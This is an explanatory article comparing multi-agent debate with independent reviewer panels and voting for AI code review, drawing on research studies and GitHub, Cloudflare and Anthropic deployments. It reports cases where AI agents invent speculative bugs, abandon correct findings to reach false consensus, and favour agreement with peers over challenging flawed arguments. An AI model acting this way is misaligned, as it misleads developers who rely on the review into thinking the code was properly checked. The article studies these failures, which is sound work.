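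Qiu and Gill describe two failures they found in the transcripts. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic, which was supposed to remove weak findings, accepted them all and added a speculative bug of its own. A formatting step then turned each item into a separate comment. The grader marked three of the five as fabricated, and F1 on that pull request was 0.250.

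The other failure is worse for the theory because the critic was right. The reviewer had approved the change, and the critic raised a concern that the researchers later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file that cited no code, and the critic gave in. The agreed review left out the bug and had an F1 of 0.286. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, caught the same bug and scored 0.667.

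In both cases the agents reached false consensus. The prompts allowed the critic two verdicts, agree or disagree, and the exchange continued until the critic agreed. An unsupported reply could therefore end the argument, as a bare "I agree" did in the puzzle about the gems. For a developer who sees only the final review, false consensus may be more misleading than one reviewer's mistake, because two agents appear to have checked the code.

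Qiu and Gill responded by changing the prompts. The critic now had to choose one of three verdicts:

- It agrees, and the reviewer keeps every finding as it is.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer corrects or drops the finding.
- It doubts a finding but has no code to cite against it, and the reviewer must then find code that either confirms the bug or refutes it.

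With these rules, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five results. The third verdict deals with hedged concerns like those in the first failure, because the reviewer can no longer keep them without evidence or drop them just to end the discussion. The new prompt also tells the reviewer to include bugs that the critic adds. That would have kept the bug from the second failure in the review, but it ends the debate on those bugs and would let in the critic's false alarms just as easily.

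The evidence for the improvement is thin. Qiu and Gill tested the new prompts only on the same 100 pull requests whose failures had led them to write those prompts, so the prompts may do less well on others. They also revised the prompts for debate but not for the other designs. A single reviewer might also have improved if instructed to find confirming code for every doubtful finding or drop it.

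Rewording the prompts moved debate's F1 from 0.038 below the single reviewer's to 0.038 above it, with the same agents in the same arrangement. That change is twice as large as the difference between the single reviewer and either version of debate. A team that adopts debate because of the 0.533 result therefore needs to adopt the rules about evidence too, and then test them on its own pull requests. The SWE-bench run didn't test those rules, because it used the older prompts with two verdicts.

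### Prosecution and defence

*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more formal arrangement called VulTrial, a mock court for finding vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. One agent, in the role of security researcher, lists possible vulnerabilities and gives the reason for each and its likely impact. A second agent defends the code in the role of its author, and must either refute each charge or accept it and propose a fix. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board then rules on each charge. The system flags the code only if the board finds at least one charge valid, severe and in need of an immediate fix.

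The test used 435 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities. Each pair has a vulnerable function and a harmless one that shares at least 80% of its text. A system gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the harmless one. With GPT-4o, a single agent got 9.2% of pairs right and VulTrial got 18.6%, which the paper reports as a 102% improvement.

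The rest of the results make that much less impressive. The share of pairs in which the system flagged both functions rose from 9.9% to 41.2%. Adding up the outcomes for each kind of function gives the following rates:

| System | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19% | 17% | 54% |
| VulTrial | 60% | 53% | 53% |

VulTrial therefore found three times as many vulnerabilities as the single agent, but it also raised three times as many false alarms. Precision hardly changed, and because half the functions were vulnerable, flagging all of them would give a precision of 50%. Tossing a coin for each function would get both right in 25% of pairs, more than VulTrial did. VulTrial was slightly better than the single agent at telling the functions apart: when it gave the two functions in a pair different verdicts, it was right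 62% of the time, against 58% for the single agent. But most of the headline gain comes from flagging code more readily, and a team could probably get the same effect by telling one reviewer to be less cautious about flagging code.

Widyasari and colleagues also tested the effect of a challenge more directly by removing agents one at a time. They used a version of the system whose moderator they had trained on 50 example pairs, and which got 22.1% of pairs right. This version flagged 47% of the harmless functions, compared with 74% when the agent that defends the code was removed, which supports the claim that a challenge exposes false alarms. But the defending agent got rid of real findings almost as readily as false ones, lowering the share of vulnerable functions flagged from 78% to 57%.

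The share of correct pairs fell with more rounds of argument, from 22.1% with one round to 20.0% with two and 18.6% with three. As the rounds went on, the agent defending the code went from accepting 1.7 charges for every one it refuted to accepting 3. The security researcher often withdrew charges that the defence had disputed. Both sides conceded points, as Qiu and Gill's agents did, even though their roles were meant to keep them opposed.

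GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a newer one might judge the charges better. The court has since gone into practical use. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a Singapore research group built with the government's technology agency, and which monitors more than 127,000 open-source repositories. By March 2026 it had found 203 vulnerabilities that the projects' own developers confirmed and fixed, 118 of which had entries in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws.

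It is unclear how much of this is due to the court. Zhang and colleagues list as one of their lessons that debate catches what single models miss, but they give no results for the system without debate. The court is one of three stages in the open-source version. The first stage compares code with known vulnerabilities, and any function it flags skips the court, so some of the 203 may never have been debated. A filter then clears functions that look safe so that the more expensive court reviews only the rest, which means the court can't recover a vulnerability that the filter has dismissed.

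*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the opposing agents an even simpler job, disproving each suspected defect before a person reports it. Over 31 days, the method rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. If most of those rejections were right, it spared maintainers well over a hundred bad reports. But the rejection rate doesn't show how many real defects it also rejected, and judging by VulTrial's defender, the number could be large. The challenge only filters candidates, since Agarwal states that the agents discovered no vulnerability on their own.

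### A team that reports 7% false alarms

One team uses 22 pairs of agents for ordinary code review on a codebase with 22 services. Its own account, *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, puts false alarms at about 7% across more than 500 pull requests, compared with 30% to 60% when a single agent reviewed the same codebase.

Each service has a reviewer, which is told to assume that the code contains errors, and a developer agent, which defends the code with evidence. The developer agent rules each finding valid, invalid or ambiguous. It must cite specific code to reject a finding, much as in Qiu and Gill's revised prompts. Ambiguous findings go to a person. The final report shows developers the rejected findings and the reasons for rejecting them.

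Supporters of debate have examples like these in mind. One reviewer reported that a component was unused, but the developer agent found two places outside the diff that used it. Another reviewer warned that a database query lacked the usual protection against showing one customer's data to another. The developer agent traced seven related files and found that the service deliberately filtered by customer in its own code. One finding that survived the debate was a permission check, in a 183-file change, that looked up the wrong kind of identifier.

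In a separate debate, agents argue over whether the change should exist at all. This debate runs on the roughly 5% to 15% of pull requests that show signs of unnecessary complexity, such as changes to three or more services. One agent looks for a simpler solution, another defends the existing one, and a third decides. Reviewers who only look for bugs would approve a well-written feature that duplicates one the company already has, so this may be a better use for debate than arguing over individual lines. The team gives no figures for how often it leads to a better design.

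The 7% false-alarm rate is the share of findings that the developer agents rejected, so it depends on the system's own judgment. In nine consecutive pull requests that the team describes in detail, the developer agents accepted 101 of 112 findings, rejected 8 and marked 3 as ambiguous. People check about a tenth of the rejections each week. This can catch real bugs that the agents dismissed, but not false alarms that they accepted, which make the reported rate too low. The team acknowledges that nobody outside has audited the figures and that it has no comparison with human review of the same pull requests.

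Even taken at face value, the debate does not account for most of the fall to 7%. The rate counts findings before the system removes the rejected ones, so it measures the quality of the reviewers' findings as they entered the debate. The debate could then remove only the remaining 7%. A likelier cause is that each reviewer specialises in one service, which a team could arrange without adding agents to argue against the reviewers. The reviewers' instructions also require a specific code path, input and wrong outcome for every finding, and warn that another agent will attack it. The warning may well make the reviewers more careful, but a few more lines in the prompt would give a single reviewer the same instructions.

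## The case for several reviewers who work independently

In one of Qiu and Gill's debates, the critic found a real bug but withdrew it after a reply that cited no code. Reviewers who never read one another's comments can't be talked out of a bug this way. People who favour independent reviewers agree with supporters of debate that one reading of the code misses too much, but they don't think the reviewers need to talk to one another.

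Extra reviewers help because two sessions with the same model, prompt and code can check different things. One reviewer of the shop function might try 45 products while another focuses on page 0. Agents in a debate tend to lose this variety because each reads the others' reasoning and may move towards it. Independent reviewers can also run at the same time, so the team waits only for the slowest one, while each round of a debate can start only after the previous round ends.

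### What extra readings add

Suppose each reviewer finds a certain bug with probability p, and that one reviewer's success or failure doesn't change the odds for the others. Each misses the bug with probability 1 − p, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one finds it is therefore:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If four independent reviewers each have a 40% chance of finding a bug, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%. GitHub explains its review panels with the same formula, according to the Korean news report *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026). In GitHub's example, a reviewer that finds a bug 60% of the time has an 84% chance of finding it in two runs and a 94% chance in three.

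False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each of the four reviewers has a 10% chance of raising a particular false alarm, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them will, so a team that keeps every finding catches more real bugs but also gets more false alarms.

Voting is the simplest way to cut the noise. Suppose the panel reports a finding only if at least two reviewers raise it. The formula must then also subtract the cases in which exactly one reviewer does so:

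P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

This gives 1 − 0.130 − 0.346, or 52%, for the bug and 5% for the false alarm. The table also shows the precision each rule would have on a change with 10 such bugs and 40 harmless places that could each cause a false alarm.

| Rule | Chance of reporting a real bug | Chance of reporting a false alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 10% | 50% |
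| Four reviewers, any one is enough | 87% | 34% | 39% |
| Four reviewers, at least two | 52% | 5% | 71% |
| Four reviewers, at least three | 18% | 0.4% | 92% |

When four reviewers work independently and an issue is reported only if at least two of them flag it, they catch more real bugs and raise fewer false alarms than a single reviewer. Changing a single reviewer's prompt usually can't achieve both, because it misses more real bugs when told to be cautious and raises more false alarms when told to be bolder.

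But this rule only helps with bugs that are fairly easy to notice. When a finding needs two votes out of four, the panel reports it more often than a single reviewer would only if each reviewer has more than about a 23% chance of raising it. Below that, the panel reports it less often. A subtle bug that each reviewer finds 10% of the time has only a 5% chance of reaching the developer, the same as the false alarm in the table. Votes measure how readily reviewers notice something, which is only a rough guide to whether it is true. Voting therefore tends to remove the hard bugs, which may be the reason the team wanted more reviewers.

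### Blind spots that reviewers share

The formulas assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Separate sessions stop reviewers from influencing one another, but copies of one model still have the same training and usually the same prompt, so they may all miss the same bug.

A reviewer with 40% recall may miss the same bugs on every reading. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of finding each of half the bugs and no chance of finding the rest. One reading finds 40% of the bugs on average, but four find only about 50%, compared with 87% if every bug had a 40% chance of being found each time. In a milder case, where the chances are 70% for half the bugs and 10% for the rest, four readings find 67%. A team can check which case it is closer to by running its reviewer several times on code with known bugs and counting the new ones each run finds. 송 reports that at GitHub the benefit of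 repeating one model fades after the third run, because its training has left some bugs that it rarely catches however many times it runs.

Reviewers can also share false alarms, and voting can make these more likely to reach the developer. None of the fresh reviewers of the shop function knows that the old front page links to page 0. If each has a 50% chance of objecting to lines 4 and 5, at least two of the four object 69% of the time. The developer then gets the false alarm more often than from one reviewer, and with more apparent support. Telling the reviewers about the front page would help more than adding a fifth.

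One easy way to make copies of a model differ is to give them different personalities. *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reviewers of answers to exam-style questions, telling some to be conservative and others aggressive. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and test. The aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers, and the researchers concluded that the models' ordinary randomness already produced as much variety as the personalities did.

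### Panels of different models

Using models from different companies should help more, since their training differs. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, studied one software team that sent its code to between two and four models, each in a separate session. A person then decided which findings were real, working from a draft by a Claude model. Of the 154 defects confirmed across 18 pieces of work, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. No model had a recall above about 64%.

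Stone also calculated how much of the total list of defects a panel would cover. One provider covered 33.6% on average and two covered 57.1%. Part of that increase comes from the second provider reviewing code that the first had not reviewed. No piece of work went to all five providers in the study, and the calculation counts a defect as missed by providers that were never given the code. On the code they did review, the models found 51% of the confirmed defects on average.

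The low overlap between models is also weak evidence that they have different strengths. The typical pair agreed on about 37% of their combined findings. Two reviewers who each found a random 51% of the defects, independently of each other, would agree on only 34%, so two runs of one model might have differed nearly as much. Stone couldn't test this because the team never ran the same model twice on the same code. Each model's true recall is probably lower than 51%, because the list of defects consists almost entirely of ones that some model found. If so, chance alone would produce even less overlap, and the models share more strengths and blind spots than independent reviewers would.

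A more recent comparison has the same gap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source packages for vulnerabilities. All three models flagged just one of the 121 potential issues, and 100 came from a single model. Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may be variation between runs. Some must also be over false alarms, since Echo ran automated tests on only 55 serious findings and 13 of those failed.

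A small experiment by the blogger clementzach suggests that models are worse at catching bugs in code they wrote themselves. Two cheap models from OpenAI and Google solved short Python exercises, then reviewed their own programs and each other's. The odds that a model caught a bug were about a third lower when it reviewed its own program. A panel of different models avoids relying entirely on the one that wrote the code. However, the final programs had about as many errors whichever model reviewed them, because reviews seldom turned a broken program into a working one.

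The best test of mixing models comes from GitHub because it held the budget constant. GitHub used ReviewBench, an open benchmark built on representative GitHub pull requests (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026, *ReviewBench*). Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports that the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs at $3 a review, while a mixture of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2% at the same cost. The mixture recovered about one in eight of the critical bugs that the best single-model setup missed. The 4.9-point gain is far smaller than the 23.5 points in Stone's coverage calculation, as one would expect when the mixed panel gets no extra readings.

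Even 4.9 points may slightly overstate the advantage of mixed setups. 송 relays GitHub's explanation that the mixed setups include the single-model setups as special cases, so the best mixed result can never be worse than the best single-model result. Choosing the winner from a larger set also makes a high score by luck more likely. GitHub could rule this out by choosing the best setup of each kind on half of the pull requests and comparing the two on the other half.

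### Turning several reviews into one

A vote works only if the program can match differently worded comments about the same bug. GitHub's system does this with a single call to a language model, then counts how many reviewers raised each issue. This is quick and cheap, but someone has to choose the threshold.

송 describes an example from GitHub that shows how much depends on that choice. Three reviewers read a change to a program that caches product data, storing it temporarily to avoid looking it up again. All three noticed that the code gave the expiry time in seconds when the cache expected milliseconds. Two noticed that the cache kept old data after somebody renamed a product. One wrongly warned that the program would crash if a product was missing, a case that a file outside the diff already handled.

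| Votes needed | Findings reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both bugs and the false alarm | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | Both bugs | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | The expiry bug only | 100% | 50% |

A threshold of two votes works perfectly here only because the false alarm happened to get fewer votes than either bug. If only one reviewer had noticed the old data, no threshold could have kept that bug and removed the false alarm. Bugs that only one reviewer finds seem to be common. In Stone's data, a two-vote rule would have discarded the 87 confirmed defects that only one model found.

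Another approach is to have an agent read the reviews and weigh their reasons. Wang and colleagues designed MARS, short for Multi-Agent Review System, on the model of academic peer review, as a cheaper alternative to debate. It works as follows:

1. An author agent answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. Several reviewers separately read the question, the reasoning and the answer. Each accepts or rejects the answer, states how confident it is and gives its reasons. A reviewer that rejects the answer has to identify the error.
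3. A meta-reviewer reads the answer and all the reviews, resolves any contradictions between them, and makes the final decision.
4. If the meta-reviewer accepts the answer, the process ends. If it rejects the answer, it sends the author its reasons and suggestions, and the author revises. The new version goes back to the reviewers until the meta-reviewer accepts it or the process reaches a set limit.

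The author sees only the meta-reviewer's feedback, so it doesn't have to choose between conflicting comments. In one example, the author had to find the weight of the last of four dogs. It correctly worked out that the last dog weighed 22 times as much as the first, whose weight was given as 10 pounds, but then set the last dog's weight to 10. Both reviewers rejected the answer, but only one identified the mistake, pointing out that it contradicted the question. The meta-reviewer passed on that explanation, and the author corrected the answer to 220 pounds. With a vote, the author would have learned only that both reviewers objected.

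Models often state too much confidence in their reviews, so MARS also computes a score from the probabilities that the model assigned to the N tokens of its review as it wrote them:

confidence = exp((1/N) × Σ log P(token))

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. The score is harder to inflate than a stated number, but it measures how predictable the wording was, so a reviewer that repeats a common misconception in standard phrases could score highly.

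Wang and colleagues compared MARS with debate on three sets of questions and five models, using the same number of agents in each. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini got 43.3% right alone, 47.5% with debate and 48.3% with MARS. Each figure is an average of three runs of 100 questions, so the difference between MARS and debate is too small to matter. MARS roughly matched debate in most comparisons while using about half as many tokens. Letting the agents talk to each other apparently added little on these questions.

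The researchers also mixed models between the roles. Accuracy on GPQA never exceeded 39.0% with the weaker GPT-3.5 as author, even when the stronger Mixtral filled every other role, and never fell below 41.7% with Mixtral as author. The stronger reviewers did not make up for the weaker author, which fits Xiang and colleagues' finding that a team did at least as well when the stronger model wrote the code.

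These were older models answering questions with one right answer. A code review can have many findings, so a single decision to accept or reject the work does not determine which comments the developer should see. The meta-reviewer can also overturn a correct answer, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. When Qiu and Gill used MARS to review pull requests, it scored barely higher than one reviewer.

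The meta-reviewer in MARS judges from the answer and the reviews, while a verifier can look for more evidence. In GitHub's cache example, a verifier can open the file outside the diff, see that the program already handles missing products, and drop the false alarm. It can also keep both real bugs without counting votes.

Suppose a verifier confirms 80% of the real bugs it checks and wrongly confirms 20% of the false alarms. If it checks everything the four reviewers in the first table reported, a real bug reaches the developer 70% of the time (0.87 × 0.8) and a false alarm 7% of the time (0.34 × 0.2). Requiring two votes gave 52% and 5%. With three verifiers that decide by majority and make independent errors, the figures improve to 78% and 4%.

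The difference is greatest for subtle bugs. A bug that each reviewer finds 10% of the time is reported to the developer 31% of the time when three verifiers check each finding, compared with 5% when two of the original reviewers have to notice it. The verifiers do better because they are given a specific claim to check and don't have to spot the bug themselves.

The 80% and 20% are assumptions, and a real verifier may do much worse. The agent that defended the code in Widyasari and colleagues' mock court rejected real findings almost as readily as false ones. If the verifier is the same model as the reviewers, it may also share the misunderstanding that caused a false alarm. A verifier is most likely to help when it can confirm or rule out a finding by running the function or locating the code that calls it.

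### GitHub's panels

GitHub, Cloudflare and Anthropic all run review systems with several agents. None of them is a debate, because reviewers can't respond to each other or to an agent that drops one of their findings.

GitHub moved to this design during 2026. In August, GitHub's *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026) described two levels of review, Lite for simple changes and Balanced for changes that needed a model with stronger reasoning. In October, GitHub published a test on live pull requests that compared the single reviewer in its Lite tier with several independent runs combined into one review. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* reports that, with the combined runs, recall rose by 13.6% and the cost per review fell by 8%. The share of comments that an AI model judged to have prompted a code change rose by 8%,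 and the comments shifted from minor suggestions towards moderate and critical problems.

These are relative changes, so if the single reviewer had found 50% of the problems, the panel would have found about 57%. Cost fell even though several runs of the same reviewer should cost several times as much. Each run must therefore have been much cheaper than the old single review, probably because GitHub used a smaller model or had it reason less. The test mainly supports the claim that a few cheap reviews can beat one expensive review. It does not show how much GitHub would gain from running the original reviewer several times.

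It is still the most relevant evidence for this position because GitHub tested the panel on real work and compared it with the reviewer it replaced. However, GitHub estimates recall from how much human review a pull request still needs after the AI review, so a bug that both the AI and the human reviewers miss doesn't count against the panel.

By December, GitHub had rebuilt both tiers as panels and added a third, Max. The table combines details from 송 and Help Net Security. The recall figures are GitHub's own estimates.

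| Tier | Reviewers | How the system combines findings | Estimated recall | Where GitHub tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna | Voting | 57% | Experiments with Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside GitHub |
| Balanced | Three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra checks and merges them | 61% | The same experiments as Lite |
| Max | Eight reviewers across three models | Another reviewer checks and merges them | 67% | 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft |

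The last six points can't be attributed to going from three reviewers to eight, because GitHub tested Max on different code, written by its own and Microsoft's developers, and bugs in that code may be easier or harder to find. Lite and Balanced are a fairer comparison, but GitHub also changed the model and how findings are combined. Balanced finds more than Lite with fewer reviewers, so better reviewers, the checker or both must have made up for the smaller number.

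The figures give a rough idea of how far real panels fall short of the simple formula. If eight independent reviewers each found 40% of the bugs, together they would find 98%. Max found an estimated 67%. The checker may have dropped some real findings, but much of the difference is probably due to reviewers missing the same bugs.

Balanced had the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. Max's extra reviewers left about two findings per review, compared with just over one for each of the other tiers, but a slightly smaller share of them were right. GitHub intends Max for a final check before merging, when a missed bug matters more. At a median of $7.90 a review, few teams would run it on every small edit.

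The tiers also suggest that GitHub doesn't consider mixing models essential. The reviewers in Lite and Balanced are all copies of one model, and only Max mixes models. Mixing may help less with cheaper models, or may not be worth the trouble at a lower price.

### Specialists at Cloudflare, verifiers at Anthropic

Cloudflare gets variety by giving its reviewers different jobs. They specialize in security, performance, documentation, code quality, release management and the company's internal engineering rules. The agent that coordinates them doesn't control which files they open or how they search the codebase.

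Voting would work badly with these specialists. If only the security specialist looks for security flaws, a real flaw may never get a second vote. The coordinator therefore has to judge each finding on its merits, as the meta-reviewer does in MARS. Specialisation also means fewer readings for each kind of bug. With seven specialists, the code may be read only once for security, so the gain has to come from each reviewer's narrower brief rather than from repetition.

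Cloudflare reports that the system has reviewed tens of thousands of merge requests, its term for pull requests, and flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy". This is the company's assessment of its own system, and the accuracy of its comments doesn't measure how many bugs the specialists miss. Cloudflare built the system after trying a single model with a general prompt, which produced vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling where the code already had it. The company calls that prompt half-baked, so the poor results are as much a reason to write a better prompt as to use seven reviewers.

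Anthropic's Code Review uses more agents for larger and more complex changes. Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests* gives the company's figures from its own use before the March 2026 release. The system reported findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 findings per pull request. For pull requests under 50 lines, it reported findings on 31%, with an average of 0.5 per pull request. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

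That last figure counts only the comments that engineers marked as incorrect, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It leaves out doubtful comments that engineers ignored or addressed with a harmless change. Anthropic's figures also don't include recall, because nobody knows how many bugs were in the code. An excellent reviewer could produce these figures, but so could one that reports only obvious problems.

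By October, Anthropic had a separate group of verifier agents vote on each finding, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post by the company. The system posts a finding only if enough of them agree, and it leaves out comments that are only about style or tidying. The estimate with three verifiers uses this arrangement, in which a bug that only one reviewer noticed can still pass the vote. An unresolved finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or explains why no fix is needed, so a false alarm that passes the vote takes up somebody's time.

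Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that the product was generally available by November, with Quick, Standard and Deep levels. Anthropic says that between June and September, the number of pull requests merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled, while the share the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. These results can't be attributed to the panel alone, because Anthropic's process also includes automated tests, a separate security review, human approval for risky changes and a gradual release to users.

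Before an engineer opens a pull request, a single agent also reviews the diff in a fresh context, and Claude fixes problems in most changes at least once before a person looks at them. The panel therefore reads code from which this cheaper review may already have removed the easier bugs. To measure what the panel adds, Anthropic would have to count the real bugs it catches after that review and compare that number with how many a second fresh-context reviewer would catch at the same point.

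## Whether agents that confer do better than agents that work alone

Supporters of debate and supporters of independent reviewers both want several readings of the code, but they disagree about whether the reviewers should then see one another's answers. Early evidence favoured sharing answers. In Du and colleagues' arithmetic test, three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 13 points higher after debating than by majority vote.

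Later tests have mostly not found such a gap. Smit and colleagues questioned it in 2023. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, counts their study among several in which debate did not reliably beat either one well-prompted model or repeated independent answers from that model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks and found the same, even when the debates used more computation. But Qian also cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues in which the method that won at equal budgets depended on the size of the budget.

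### When agents only count answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical reason why conversation might add so little. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers α, one for each of K possible answers. The probability that the agent gives answer k is that number's share of the total:

P(answer k) = α_k / (α_1 + … + α_K)

In each round of debate, the agent adds 1 to α_k for every neighbour whose latest answer was k, counting itself as a neighbour. So an answer that many agents give becomes more likely in the next round, whether or not it is right.

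Let p_t be an agent's belief in the correct answer after round t. Choi and colleagues prove that if the neighbours' average belief in the correct answer equals the agent's own, then

E[p_t | beliefs after round t − 1] = p_(t−1)

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. They go up and down, but the best forecast of the total after the next round is always the current total. Similarly, a round of debate may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but on average it does neither.

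Suppose five reviewers each say whether line 6 of the shop function has a bug. Each starts with α = 3 for "yes" and 2 for "no", so each says "yes" 60% of the time. On average, three of the five say "yes", and each reviewer's belief in "yes" becomes (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 60%. If four say "yes", the belief rises to 70%, and if two do, it falls to 50%.

A vote works better without debate. If five reviewers work independently, the chance that at least three say "yes" is 68%, eight points higher than for one reviewer. If they debate for one round before voting, the chance falls slightly, to 67%, because all five have updated on the same set of answers, which makes them more likely to be wrong together. The theorem concerns each agent's belief, not the group's final vote, so debate can make the vote worse even when the average agent's belief stays the same.

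Some direct evidence suggests that conferring makes agents more alike. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three small models discuss how news events would affect inflation. Their wording was less varied when they could read one another's messages, by 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is modest, and agents can use similar words without making the same mistakes.

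Choi and colleagues tested their explanation with five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. They tried three patterns of communication, each for two, three and five rounds. The table shows average accuracy, using the best of these nine combinations for debate.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
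| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, best debate (two rounds) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| The same debate after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Voting won even though the comparison used the best version of debate, chosen after the results were known. However, the results varied a lot around the averages. Much of Qwen's gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. A single Qwen agent scored 81%, so these debates seem to have lowered accuracy, which a model of neutral updating does not predict. On medical and common-sense questions, the same two-round debate beat the vote by one to three points. With a larger Qwen model, the best debate and the vote were nearly level on school mathematics, at 94.0% and 94.3%, while one agent scored 75.7%.

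These results don't show that voting is the right rule for code review. Choi and colleagues' result in favour of voting assumes that an agent's most likely answer is the correct one. When a bug is subtle, an agent will most likely find nothing wrong, so a majority vote tends to drop the bug, as does a debate that settles on the majority view. A review is also a list of comments rather than a choice between fixed answers. When Choi and colleagues tested debate on summary writing, where there was nothing to vote on, scores hardly changed from round to round.

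### What the counting model leaves out

The agents in the model count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If one reviewer writes "try 45 products and ask for page 3", the message counts only as one more "yes", which on its own would raise a belief of 3 in 5 to 4 in 6, or 67%. A real agent can run the function and see the empty list. Its belief should then rise close to 100%, whatever the other four reviewers said. The martingale result holds only while everything the agents learn from one another comes from beliefs they already had, so it doesn't apply when an agent learns something new by running the code.

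A better-informed reviewer also breaks the condition in the theorem, but the benefit is limited. Suppose one reviewer says "yes" 90% of the time and the other four 60%, with the same total weight of 5 behind each belief. After one round, the four weaker reviewers rise to 63% on average and the expert falls to 78%, so the group's average stays at 66%. Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this for unequal agents. The expert loses as much as the others gain combined because a simple count gives every opinion the same weight.

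The group gains only if the weaker agents recognise that the expert is right, and often they don't. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* mixed models of different ability and found that accuracy could fall over the course of a debate even when the stronger models were in the majority. It attributes this to models frequently giving up correct answers after reading a peer's reasoning, and favouring agreement over challenging a flawed argument.

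Choi and colleagues also measured how much debate could gain if the program made agents keep a correct answer once they reached it. After five rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen's debates was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for a vote without debate. This method cannot be used on new problems because it requires the correct answer in advance. They then tested a usable version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It raised the accuracy of two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote.

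In code review, an input that makes the function fail is a better basis for accepting a finding than a majority vote. Once a reviewer has such an input, the system can protect the finding from further argument. This works for bugs that somebody can reproduce, but not for a missing requirement or a poor design, where the reviewers still have only one another's reasoning to go on.

### Debate against the same work done alone

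Debate gives an agent several chances to revise its answer, and revising may help even without input from other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of revising from the effect of conferring. Teams of ten identical agents answered difficult mathematics and science questions over three rounds, and the most common answer became the team's answer. In the debate condition, each agent read its nine peers' answers and shortened reasoning before revising. In a second condition, each agent got the same prompt to revise and its own previous answer, but nothing from its peers. In a third, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone makes a difference.

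| Questions and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Science and logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Science and logic, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
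| Science and logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Revising alone beat debate in every row. Qwen's score in mathematics more than doubled with debate, but it was slightly higher when the agents revised alone or read about other problems. Debate was significantly worse than the better of these two controls in four of the six rows, and the differences for Llama may be due to chance.

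The ten agents that revised alone still voted as a team at the end, so the result supports using several independent reviewers at least as much as using a single one. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested one agent that had ten times the usual output allowance to check its own work, and report that it matched or beat the full debate.

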